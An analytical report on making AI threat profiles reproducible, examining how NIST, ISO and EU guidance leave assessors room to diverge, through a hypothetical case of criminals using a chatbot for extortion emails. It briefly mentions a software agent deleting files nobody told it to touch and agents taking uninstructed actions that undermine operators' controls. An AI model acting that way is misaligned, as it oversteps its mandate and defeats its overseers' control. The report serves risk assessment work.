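# Reproducible threat profiles for AI systems and their relation to risk management standards

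## What a threat profile is and what makes it reproducible

A threat profile of an AI system is a written record of one way the system could lead to harm. It lists who or what starts the harm, the steps that lead to the damage, what the AI system contributes, and how likely and severe the result is. Developers can use these records to decide what to test and which safeguards to build before release. A profile is reproducible if a second team using the same material and procedure produces the same profile. This is a demanding condition, and much published guidance leaves assessors to make the choices that determine whether it is met.

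### Threat, source and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30, Revision 1, 2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system. It lists the ways this can happen as unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or alteration of information, and denial of service. That list is too short for AI systems. A fraudster who pays for an ordinary chatbot account and asks for a convincing letter does none of these things. For AI systems, it is therefore better to count as a threat any circumstance, event or course of action that could cause harm with the system, through it or to it.

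A threat source is whoever or whatever a threat comes from. Attackers, whom security writers call threat actors, are the obvious example, but NIST's 2012 list also includes human error, equipment failure and disasters. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline. The cause could be an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. AI systems add their own uninstructed behaviour, which fits poorly on that list, as when a software agent assigned to tidy a folder deletes files that nobody told it to touch. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also tells developers to plan for ordinary accidents, such as users trusting a wrong answer or relying on safeguards that do not exist.

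Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. NIST splits the likelihood into the chance that an event starts and the chance that it does damage once it has started. The first chance needs a time frame. An attempted fraud that is improbable this week may be close to certain within the year, so two teams with the same beliefs can write down different likelihoods if they assume different time frames.

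Threat modelling means finding and describing threats, and a threat profile is the written result. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on securing AI systems, uses the terms in nearly the same way, though its "threat profile report" covers a whole system, ranks many threats and recommends countermeasures.

### Threats to a system and threats from it

The examples in that chapter are mostly threats to an AI system, such as an attacker slipping false data into the training set, stealing the finished model, or planting malicious code in a software library the model depends on.

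People outside an AI system may be harmed even when the model works exactly as its builders intended. The threat profile then needs to record how much the system contributed to the harm, which a conventional security record can leave out. This contribution is called the marginal risk. It excludes harm that criminals would have done without the model, such as through emails they wrote themselves.

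A threat to a system can lead to a threat from it, since a thief who copies a model may then use it without the developer's safeguards, but the two require different evidence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a NIST draft, accordingly separates unauthorised access, meaning a break-in, from unauthorised use, where someone with a legitimate account uses the model for a forbidden purpose. The discussion below mainly concerns threats from a system, which are harder to profile because much of what leads to harm happens where the developer never sees it.

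### Where the term comes from

The term "threat profile" goes back at least to OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation), a method for assessing information security risks. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with a telemedicine research centre to help the US Department of Defense comply with a new law on the privacy of health records. The institute (2007) dates the first framework to 1999.

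*Introduction to the OCTAVE Approach* (Alberts, Dorofee and colleagues, 2003) calls the first of OCTAVE's three phases "Build Asset-Based Threat Profiles". In this phase, a small team of the organisation's staff selects its most important information and systems, then records the security each one needs and identifies the threats to it. An OCTAVE profile records five things about a threat: the asset (for example, a hospital's patient database), the actor (a former employee), the means of access (the internal network), the motive (deliberate intent) and the outcome (disclosure).

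Most of this applies to AI, but the asset entry is an imperfect fit. In OCTAVE, the asset is the thing under attack, and it belongs to the organisation doing the assessment. In a threat from an AI system, the AI is the tool, and the victims are usually strangers to the developer. None of OCTAVE's five entries covers what the tool contributes.

OCTAVE also shows that a method can specify its required outputs without determining what they contain. Alberts and colleagues state that more than one set of activities can produce these outputs, so OCTAVE does not prescribe a single set. Even with hundreds of pages of documentation, two teams could both follow the method faithfully and identify different threats. When the Software Engineering Institute redesigned OCTAVE in 2007, it listed repeatability and "consistent and comparable results" among the requirements. It argued that a more structured,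 less ambiguous process would suit organisations that found the older versions too cumbersome.

Current uses of the term "threat profile" differ in how much one profile covers. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026) uses it for the whole collection of scenarios that seriously concern an organisation. The guide offers nine data elements for each scenario, including potential actors, motives, vulnerabilities and impacts, and leaves estimates of likelihood to further analysis. In this report, a threat profile is a record of a single threat, which is close to what the guide calls a scenario. Two teams can tell whether their profiles agree only if both use the same unit.

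An "AI RMF profile" adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance from 2023, to a sector, a use or a technology. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, describes the operative content of NIST's own Generative AI Profile as a catalogue of suggested actions, each tied to a part of the framework. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise goes through the framework's subcategories one by one. One subcategory calls on the organisation to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Unlike a threat profile, this kind of profile does not set out a particular criminal group's route to a particular harm.

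### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

In a footnote, NIST defines reproducibility as "the ability of different experts to produce the same results from the same data". It defines repeatability as the ability to repeat an assessment later in a way that is consistent and comparable with earlier ones, which lets an organisation see trends. A developer whose own staff rate every new model by the same unwritten habits may produce highly repeatable assessments that other experts could not reproduce from the same data.

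NIST also explains how to increase both. The organisation should state which factors it assesses, how they relate, what values each can take, and whether the analysis starts from threats, assets or vulnerabilities. It should also require assessors to give a reason for every value they assign. This advice is sensible, but the same guide doesn't prescribe a method, level of detail or format, so two organisations can both follow it and produce records that can't be compared.

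A profile is valid if it is accurate. If two teams describe the same system at the same moment and their profiles contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is evidence against validity. Agreement is much weaker evidence for validity, because teams can share a mistake. A procedure that rated every threat "moderate" would be perfectly reproducible but worthless. Similarly, if a procedure admits only police reports as evidence of fraud, every team that follows it will miss the firms that pay up quietly and will underestimate the problem by about the same amount.

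A threat profile also becomes less valid as systems, threats and surroundings change, and NIST accordingly describes the validity and usefulness of any risk assessment as "bounded in time".

### Why language models make all three harder

Unlike most conventional software, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input. It picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely option. However, *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the values that language models express, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical once the lab switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on how the server groups requests. Running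 a model this way reduces throughput by roughly a third, and according to *GYROval*, the companies that serve models over the internet do not guarantee it.

Even perfectly stable test results may not be valid. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60 per cent of the time will answer it correctly every time at temperature zero. *GYROval* cites a calculation by Miller in which lowering the temperature from one to zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. If the public uses the model at a higher temperature, testing it at zero makes the results more repeatable but less valid.

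Rare behaviour causes a different problem, because two teams running the same test can disagree by chance or agree on a wrong result. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request once in 100 tries, and two teams each make the request 100 times. Each team has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the model comply at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so there is a 46 per cent chance that only one of them sees it. If the model complies once in 1,000 tries instead, each team's chance of seeing it falls to 9.5 per cent and the chance of disagreement falls to 17 per cent, but in 82 per cent of cases both teams wrongly report that the model never complies. Microsoft points out that even a behaviour that turns up once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

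Threat profiles can also become harder to reproduce over time. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a survey of pitfalls in security research on language models, notes that a single model name can cover several internal versions, so a later team may not be able to tell which one an earlier team tested. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT models the same prediction task over 18 months and found that one change on OpenAI's side shifted a model's error by nearly half a unit in a single day.

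*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a starker case, in which an identical protocol gave different results on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. That is an inference from one case, but a team checking a May profile in June would have had no way to tell whether the model had changed or the original work was mistaken.

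Keeping a fixed copy of the model, where the developer allows it, removes much of this problem, but hardware and software versions can also alter a model's behaviour (*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, 2026).

### A running example and six things to fix

In a hypothetical case, a company offers a general-purpose language model through its own interface. Small criminal groups open ordinary accounts and use the model to extort money from small firms by fraudulent email. Two teams receive the same files on the model and this kind of crime, and each must write a threat profile.

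Nothing so far guarantees that the profiles will match. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that governance frameworks such as the AI RMF supply no mechanism for turning a given piece of evidence into a definite result, so the outcome often depends on how the assessor reads it. That is true of the rating, but the teams can diverge well before they rate anything. There are six points at which they might. If the teams had a 90% chance of agreeing on each point, independently of the others, they would agree on all six only about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). A reproducible procedure has to fix each of them in advance.

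1. The system version and its boundary. One team might test the bare model and the other the finished product, with its filters and account checks. The procedure must say which version is under assessment, on what date, with what settings, and what counts as part of the system.

2. The threat sources. "Small criminal groups" could mean two amateurs with a free afternoon or a dozen people with a programmer among them. The model may be a great help to the amateurs and almost none to the programmer, so the teams need the same description of skill, money and time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a single capability can give rise to several profiles, because a criminal organisation and a nation state would use it differently.

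3. The method for listing routes to harm, and when to stop. Left to brainstorm, one team may find four ways from the model to a firm's bank account and the other nine. Without a rule for stopping, neither can show that its list is complete, and the teams may not even agree on what makes two routes different.

4. The evidence admitted. NIST's definition of reproducibility takes "the same data" for granted, and somebody has to make that true. Does a newspaper report of a fraud count? An expert's guess? A test that the company ran on last year's model? The procedure needs an answer to each, along with a cut-off date.

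5. The rating rule. Two teams can agree on every fact and still differ over whether a one-in-five chance is "moderate" or "high". They also need a rule for combining likelihood with severity, and the risk model in NIST's guide expressly leaves out any algorithm for doing so.

6. The record and the test of agreement. If a team writes down only its final rating, nobody can find the step at which a second team went another way. The procedure must say what each profile contains and how closely two profiles must match to count as the same, using some statistic of agreement. It must do so before anyone compares them, because a team that has already seen both profiles can nearly always find a standard by which they agree.

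## What NIST's AI risk guidance specifies and where its steps stop

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the best-known American guidance on AI risk, settles few of these six points, and NIST left most of them open on purpose. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size, in any sector, that build or use AI systems. Other NIST documents come closer to setting out a procedure, and one of them, still a draft, uses the term "threat profile".

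### Seventy-two outcomes

The framework's main part, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions. Govern concerns the organisation itself, including its policies, who is responsible for what, and how much risk it will accept. Map establishes what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks.

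NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Nearly every subcategory describes a finished result. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An organisation can easily check whether it has such a document, but the subcategory gives no guidance on what to write in it.

NIST states explicitly that the actions in the Core are not a checklist, nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. Once an organisation has set up governance, it may carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map. It may also choose only some of the subcategories. Two organisations can therefore both truthfully say they use the AI RMF even if they have taken different actions in a different order. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for the subcategories.

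NIST expects an organisation that has completed the Measure function to have "objective, repeatable, or scalable" testing processes. Read literally, the "or" allows a large automated test whose results change every week, because such a test is scalable. NIST probably did not mean this, and some subcategories support repeatability. Measure 2.1 calls for a record of the test sets, metrics and tools, which a second team would need to repeat the test. Measure 1.3 involves independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. However, assessors can review the first team's results and find them reasonable without showing that a second team would get the same results.

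In an appendix, NIST lists "concerns about reproducibility" among the problems that are new or worse in AI compared with traditional software, but none of the 72 subcategories mentions reproducibility.

### Two teams follow the framework

Suppose Team A and Team B from the running example both use the AI RMF in good faith to profile the extortion emails. They have the same files, and each team works through the subcategories most relevant to threats.

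Suppose two teams apply Map 1.1 of NIST's guidance, which requires them to document an AI system's intended purposes, beneficial uses, settings of use and types of user. Neither team lists extortion as an intended purpose. Team A lists marketers, students and programmers as users and gives fraud one line under negative impacts. Team B describes small criminal groups as a type of user, because NIST also hopes mapping will help organisations anticipate unintended uses. Both teams meet the requirements of Map 1.1, but only Team B has recorded a threat source.

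Map 4.1 concerns the technology and legal risks of a system's components, including third-party software and data. An outside supplier runs the company's account checks. Team A takes the subcategory to mean examining the supplier's contract and licences, which is natural because the only risks specifically mentioned are infringements of intellectual property and other rights. Team B tries to open an account with false details and succeeds, so only its file includes the first step on the fraudster's route.

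Map 5.1 is the part of the AI RMF closest to the rating in a threat profile. The likelihood and magnitude of each impact can be based on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders "or other data". NIST does not rank these kinds of evidence or require more than one. Suppose Team A counts incident reports and finds 40 cases in a year among a region's 100,000 small firms, a rate of 0.04 per cent. Team B surveys 1,000 of the firms and five report a case, a rate of 0.5 per cent, which is more than twelve times Team A's figure.

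The survey could be more accurate, since firms that pay quietly don't file reports, but it could also include emails that no AI wrote. Map 5.1 doesn't specify whether the teams should estimate the likelihood for one firm or for the whole region. At 40 reported cases a year, some firm in the region will almost certainly suffer one, but the chance for any given firm is tiny.

Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and documents any risks it will not or cannot measure. This is partly circular, because judging how significant a risk is depends on measurements that nobody has made yet, so each team has to start from first impressions. A team that initially considers email fraud trivial beside biological weapons can document fraud as a risk it will not measure and still satisfy Measure 1.1.

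Measure 2.7 covers the system's security and resilience "as identified in the map function", so what each team tests depends on what it mapped earlier. Team A mapped break-ins and tests for those, so it would miss the fraudster, who has a paid account and does not need to break in.

In Manage 1.2, the organisation decides which risks to deal with first, based on "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". Even if the teams had agreed on every number, they could disagree here. Suppose that the extortion has a 40 per cent chance of causing $500,000 in losses over a year, and that theft of the company's customer database has a 5 per cent chance of causing $3 million. Team A multiplies likelihood by loss, gets $200,000 for the extortion and $150,000 for the theft, and puts the extortion first. Team B looks at impact before anything else and puts the theft first. Available resources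 or methods could raise or lower a risk's priority. A cheap filter for abusive emails might be a reason to deal with the extortion immediately, or to spend the money elsewhere because the problem looks nearly solved.

An auditor who had only the AI RMF to go by would have no ground for preferring either team's file.

### Why NIST leaves the steps open

When NIST began work on the AI RMF, it listed "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" among the attributes the framework should have. The framework has to serve both a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool and a company that trains a language model, and a sensible step for one may be meaningless for the other. Fixed steps would also have become outdated. NIST published the framework in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and a threat-profiling procedure written then would have been little help with software agents that work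 unattended for hours.

NIST also had no agreed method to prescribe because, as it noted, there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. It warned that people can oversimplify or game a measurement, or overlook differences between the groups a system affects. Requiring a poor metric would have made assessments more reproducible but less valid.

Risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, is also difficult to specify. NIST argues that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application, the law, industry norms and the organisation's own priorities, and that it will change over time. Where no established guideline exists, NIST says the organisation should define its own reasonable tolerance. NIST concedes that, while this difficulty remains unresolved, there may be contexts where a risk management framework cannot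 yet readily be applied.

This is a good argument for leaving risk tolerance open, but a weaker one for leaving measurement open. A bank and a charity may properly differ over whether a one-in-five chance of some fraud is acceptable, but their priorities don't affect whether the chance is in fact one in five. NIST could in principle specify how assessors estimate and record that chance, while leaving each organisation to decide what to do about it.

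NIST's preference for diverse teams conflicts with reproducibility more directly. NIST recommends involving people with different disciplines, experience and backgrounds, including people from outside the organisation, because sharing their assumptions helps reveal hidden problems. But a reproducible result must not depend on who takes part. The two aims are compatible if a diverse group builds one list of threats and freezes it before anyone starts rating. The AI RMF does not separate the steps this way, so differences that are useful for finding threats can also affect the ratings, where they are mostly noise.

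*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* argues that governance frameworks supply no mechanism for turning evidence into a definite result. That criticism is fair to Map 5.1, but NIST had said it was not writing the kind of document that would supply one. It is more useful to ask whether anything built on top of the AI RMF closes the gap.

### Profiles, and whether more controls help

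AI RMF profiles were supposed to add the detail. NIST describes use-case profiles, for a purpose such as hiring, and cross-sectoral profiles, for a technology used in many industries, such as large language models. Temporal profiles describe how an organisation manages AI risk now or how it would like to, and comparing the two shows the gaps. NIST prescribes no template for any of these, again to allow flexibility.

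The most prominent profile is NIST's own Generative AI Profile of July 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts more than 200 actions in it, across twelve categories of risk. NIST planned to add risks and actions as evidence came in, according to the profile's text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*.

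Organisations choose among these suggestions according to their own goals and priorities, and the profile does not require them to choose the same ones. If two teams each picked 50 actions at random from a list of 200, they would have only 12 or 13 in common on average. Real teams would not choose at random and would surely overlap more.

The University of California, Berkeley's profile for general-purpose models narrows the audience to their developers. A version of the AI RMF for the financial sector, published in 2026, adds more detail, with 230 controls. Replacing 72 broad outcomes with 230 controls doesn't necessarily leave less to chance, because each control can be another point of disagreement. If two teams agree on each control 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, their chance of agreeing on all 230 is about one in ten. At 95 per cent, it falls to about one in 130,000.

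Perfect agreement is admittedly a harsh test. At 99 per cent, the teams would differ on only two or three controls, and those might be unimportant. What makes the difference is how much judgement each control leaves. Take two invented examples:

- The organisation evaluates the potential for fraudulent use of the system.
- Assessors submit the 500 requests in the annex to the version on sale, at its default settings, and count each reply that contains both a threat and a demand for payment.

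Adding controls improves reproducibility only when the new ones take a decision away from the assessor. Fifty more controls like the first would give assessors fifty more things to disagree about. The second control might be a poor test, since a real fraudster would reword any request that failed, but two teams who ran it would probably get nearly the same count.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, gives bank examiners a framework with sixteen components for evaluating how banks use AI, and a method for sorting those uses into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). A tiering method can lead two assessors to the same answer, but the regulator labels this one illustrative, so two banks could presumably use different ones.

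### An ordered process from computer security

NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessments, SP 800-30, gives an order of work, which the AI RMF lacks. The assessor prepares, conducts the assessment, communicates the results and then keeps the assessment up to date. Preparation means settling the purpose, scope, assumptions and sources of information. While conducting the assessment, the assessor identifies threat sources, then the events they could cause, then the weaknesses that would let those events do damage. The assessor then determines likelihood, impact and finally risk.

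Tables in the appendices support each task. The table of threat sources sorts attackers into types, from lone outsiders and ad hoc groups to nation states. Another lists typical threat events, such as crafting phishing emails. Others contain example rating scales.

NIST's tables help in the extortion case because they give both teams the same labels for the criminals. If one team writes "ad hoc group" and the other "established group", they can at least see that they disagree. But NIST offers the tables as examples that organisations may tailor, and it accepts that some will want to reorder the tasks.

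SP 800-30 also assumes that the organisation is assessing risks from its own information systems. Its table of events lists phishing emails as a way into those systems. In the running example, the emails go to strangers, and the company's systems work normally. This makes it unclear what counts as the weakness. Team A might decide it is that the model will write threats. Team B might decide it is that the victim firm lets one bookkeeper approve large payments. The two answers lead to different estimates of likelihood, and neither involves recording how much the model helped.

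### The draft that requires threat profiles

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) comes closest of NIST's documents to a procedure for profiling threats from AI systems. Its second draft, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute released in January 2025, sets out seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how they manage it. Each objective has practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of documents that would show what the developer did.

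Practice 1.2 is to create threat profiles, and to do so before training the model. A profile identifies four things: the actor or actors who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks needed to bring about the harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. For the extortion case, it might look like this:

- Actor: small criminal groups with ordinary accounts.
- Chain of tasks: choose a firm, find out who handles its money, write the threatening email, answer replies, collect the payment.
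- Relevance of the model: substantial for research, writing and replies; slight for choosing a firm and collecting payment.
- Harm: money lost by the firm.

The third entry, which OCTAVE's profiles lacked, records what the AI contributes to each task. From it, a reader can see that a better model would do little for a gang whose main difficulty is laundering the money. The institute stresses the general point that harm often comes at the end of a chain in which the model helps with only some of the tasks, and the other tasks may matter more.

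The developer prepares the profile before training, so it has no model to examine. Under Practice 1.1, it bases its forecast on "proxy models", meaning models already in use whose capabilities resemble those of the planned one. The institute recommends giving priority to evidence from widely deployed and well-studied models and recording how the new model will probably differ. The developer must still choose the proxy, so Team A might use the company's previous model while Team B uses a rival's more capable one and forecasts far more convincing emails.

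NIST also has no rule for how finely to divide a chain of tasks. Suppose Team A uses the five tasks above and finds that the model helps substantially with three of them, or 60 per cent. Team B splits the collection of payment into smaller tasks, such as opening accounts, recruiting people to receive the money and moving it abroad. It ends up with twelve tasks and finds that the model helps substantially with four, or a third. Someone comparing the two profiles could conclude that Team B thinks the model is less useful to criminals, although the teams may agree about what it can do.

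The draft also has no scale for "relevance", so one team may answer yes or no while another uses five grades. It sets no tiers for the actors' skill, money or time.

NIST's guidance also doesn't specify when a developer has enough threat profiles. The developer documents how it selected the profiles and "judged [them] to have adequate coverage", but it chooses the standard for adequacy itself. A note saying that a few staff members met and could think of no more profiles would satisfy the wording. NIST does recommend using real data, case studies or expert opinion to find gaps, and planning how to add profiles as new research appears. These steps should improve the list, but they don't define when it is complete.

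In Practice 1.3, the developer rates each profile by estimating the likelihood and impact of the harm it describes. NIST provides a long, sensible list of factors to consider, including the other tools criminals already have, how many criminals there are and how motivated they are, whether the model makes the crime cheaper or more frequent, and what barriers already exist. It gives no time frame, scale, or weights for combining these factors. A longer list can even make two teams' ratings differ more, since each team can in good faith give most weight to a different factor.

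The draft covers deliberate misuse but not accidental harm, so a software agent that deletes files on its own initiative would get no profile. It is also limited to serious risks to security, economic security, and public health or safety, which may or may not include extorting small firms by email. In the running example, one team could write a full profile while the other set the draft aside as irrelevant, and both could defend their reading. The institute added appendices that apply the draft to chemical, biological and cyber misuse, but none that covers fraud.

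The draft is most exact about testing. Under Practice 4.1, the developer records which tasks it used to test each threat profile and describes each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it", including the prompts and model settings. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model and, if a real attacker could put in more effort than they did, allow for that when interpreting the result. When a red team tries to get past the safeguards, the developer records the team's expertise, its level of access and how long it had. With these records, Team B could rerun Team A's tests and check whether it got the same numbers.

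A second team could not work out from the records why Team A ran those tests and not others. Under NIST's guidance, the evaluation should be reproducible, but the list of threats that determined what to evaluate need only be described. A developer could therefore provide reproducible tests of threats that a second team would never have chosen.

One item of documentation that bears on validity is the developer's comparison of its past risk assessments with the real-world outcomes of proxy models, where that information is available. A company that predicted ten cases of AI-assisted extortion a year and then saw 400 would know that its profile was badly wrong.

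NIST defends this looseness by describing the field's methods as nascent. It points out that developers may be unable to simulate a criminal's resources realistically, and that some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. It also allows developers to substitute other practices if they document them to a similar level and explain why they work at least as well. This defence is persuasive where the difficulty is scientific, as in predicting what a model will be able to do, but it does not apply to every gap. The number of tiers for criminal skill and the time frame for a likelihood are conventions, so an arbitrary choice would do if everybody used it.

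More than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society gave NIST feedback on the first draft, of July 2024. One of the main changes NIST made in response was a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk. NIST has since begun a separate document, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) describes its first draft, which recommends that evaluators start by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results.

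According to Smith, the draft describes benchmarks as best suited to structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and as less effective for tasks that are subjective or involve people. Judging whether a threatening email would frighten a bookkeeper into paying is a task of the latter kind. For threats that work by persuasion, the best-specified part of NIST's guidance may therefore cover only the evidence that is easier to gather.

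### Where the documents stand in December 2026

NIST's guidance is also changing, so a profile should record which edition it uses. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists version 1.0 as under revision, but no revised text appears to have been published. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those removals would not supply the missing steps, but they could affect Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2, which cover the make-up of the assessing team, and a different team may well find different threats. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure.

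AI 800-1, NIST's set of voluntary guidelines for developers, is nearly two years old and does not appear to have gone beyond its second draft.

An executive order directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated in September 2026, still lists the AI RMF under its original name.

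The Cyber AI Profile has become the Cyber SI Profile. Despite the similar name, it adapts a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks by people who use AI. The third part fits the extortion case, but from the victim's side. It could help a small firm prepare for convincing fraudulent emails, but it offers much less to the company whose model was used to write them.

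*NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) reported that NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026. NIST held three working sessions in April and May, and in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

Two newer documents supply small parts of what is missing. One is NIST (2026), a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, that was released in November and is open for comment until December 18. Its entries are indexed, so two teams could cite the same entry and know that they mean the same attack. It covers threats to a system, though, so it doesn't cover the extortionists, who attack nothing that belongs to the company.

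The other is a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers agents that take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls, a threat source outside AI 800-1. According to Executive Gov, the practices range from preparing for such an incident to reporting it. They mainly cover handling an incident, so a team that wants to profile the threat beforehand will need another method.

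The table compares the main documents on the six points that two teams need to have fixed. It omits the Cyber AI Profile because that document organises defensive outcomes rather than providing a method for profiling single threats.

| What a procedure must fix | AI RMF 1.0 | SP 800-30 | AI 800-1, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version and boundary | A record of purposes, tasks and scope; no rule on version or settings | Scope, as the assessor defines it at the start | Tests during training, after training and in the finished product; model settings on record |
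| Threat sources | Types of user; no list of attackers | An example list, open to tailoring | A named actor in each profile; no tiers of skill or money |
| Routes to harm and when to stop | No method | An example list of events; no stopping rule | A chain of tasks; the developer judges its own coverage |
| Evidence | Several kinds suggested, with no ranking | Sources of information, as the assessor chooses them at the start | Real data, case studies or expert opinion; no cut-off date |
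| Rating rule | Likelihood and magnitude; no scale | Example scales, open to tailoring | Likelihood, impact and marginal risk; no scale or time frame |
| Record and test of agreement | Extensive documentation; no test of agreement | Sample templates and reasons for each value; no test of agreement | Four elements for each profile and reproducible evaluations; no test of agreement between profiles |

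## What ISO standards, the EU code of practice and US state laws add

A company that finds NIST's guidance too open-ended can also use the risk standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish, separately and jointly. If it sells one of the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe, it can also sign the EU's code of practice, which is much stricter than NIST's AI RMF about what a developer must write down. But the code and the ISO and IEC standards leave developers nearly as much freedom as the AI RMF does in how they reach a rating.

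### Four standards, four jobs

ISO 31000 (2018) describes a process for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. The organisation sets the scope, context and criteria, identifies its risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, compares the results with its criteria, and deals with the risks that are too high. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies this process to AI.

Organisations that follow the standard decide what counts as a serious risk before they know how their own systems will score, which is useful. But each organisation chooses its own criteria, so two organisations can both follow the standard and judge the same threat differently.

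Two teams can also mean different things by "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), written for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. In the extortion case, if Team A started from the company's objectives, it would worry about bad publicity and might even count the extortionists' subscription fees as a benefit. Team B, working from Guide 51, would start with the people who receive the emails.

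IEC 31010 (2019) helps assessors choose among techniques. Its catalogue includes fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and structured "what if" sessions, in which a group discusses a set of prompts. If Team A drew a fault tree for a stolen payment and Team B held a what-if session about the chatbot, both would be using IEC 31010, but they would probably list different routes to harm. The catalogue helps reproducibility only if the procedure specifies one technique from it in advance.

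ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for managing all of an organisation's AI work. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering policy, roles, objectives and continuous improvement, and ISO/IEC 23894 as supplying the risk techniques. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a certificate shows

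A certificate is evidence that an auditor found a management system in place that met the standard's requirements. One requirement is a risk assessment process designed so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results. This is close to NIST's definition of repeatability, but it applies within one organisation, which designs its own process.

Suppose two certified companies sell nearly identical models. The first calls a harm "likely" if its chance over a year is above 10 per cent, and the second if it is above 50 per cent. For a fraud with a 20 per cent chance, the first company records "likely" and the second "unlikely". Each company applies its rule consistently from year to year, and its auditor can confirm this, so both deserve their certificates. But a customer who compared their records would think the first company's model was more dangerous.

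Certification doesn't require a second team to repeat the assessment without seeing the first team's answers. A certified company probably keeps better records than an uncertified one, which would help a second team if the company used one.

### The EU code, step by step

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the process. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

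A company that signs the code must complete the full process at least once before it puts a model on the market. In the first step, risk identification, the company lists possible systemic risks, taking account of incidents, similar models and information from the EU's AI Office. Whatever its list contains, it must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. This improves on the AI RMF, under which a team could set a threat aside on first impressions.

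Outside those four, the list still depends on judgement. One team might classify the extortion emails as harmful manipulation, and another might decide that crimes against small firms are not systemic. The drafters' statement supports the second reading because it describes systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older models can also write threatening emails.

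The company then develops "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and their number and level of detail must also be "appropriate". One team could therefore satisfy the code with two scenarios where another would write twenty.

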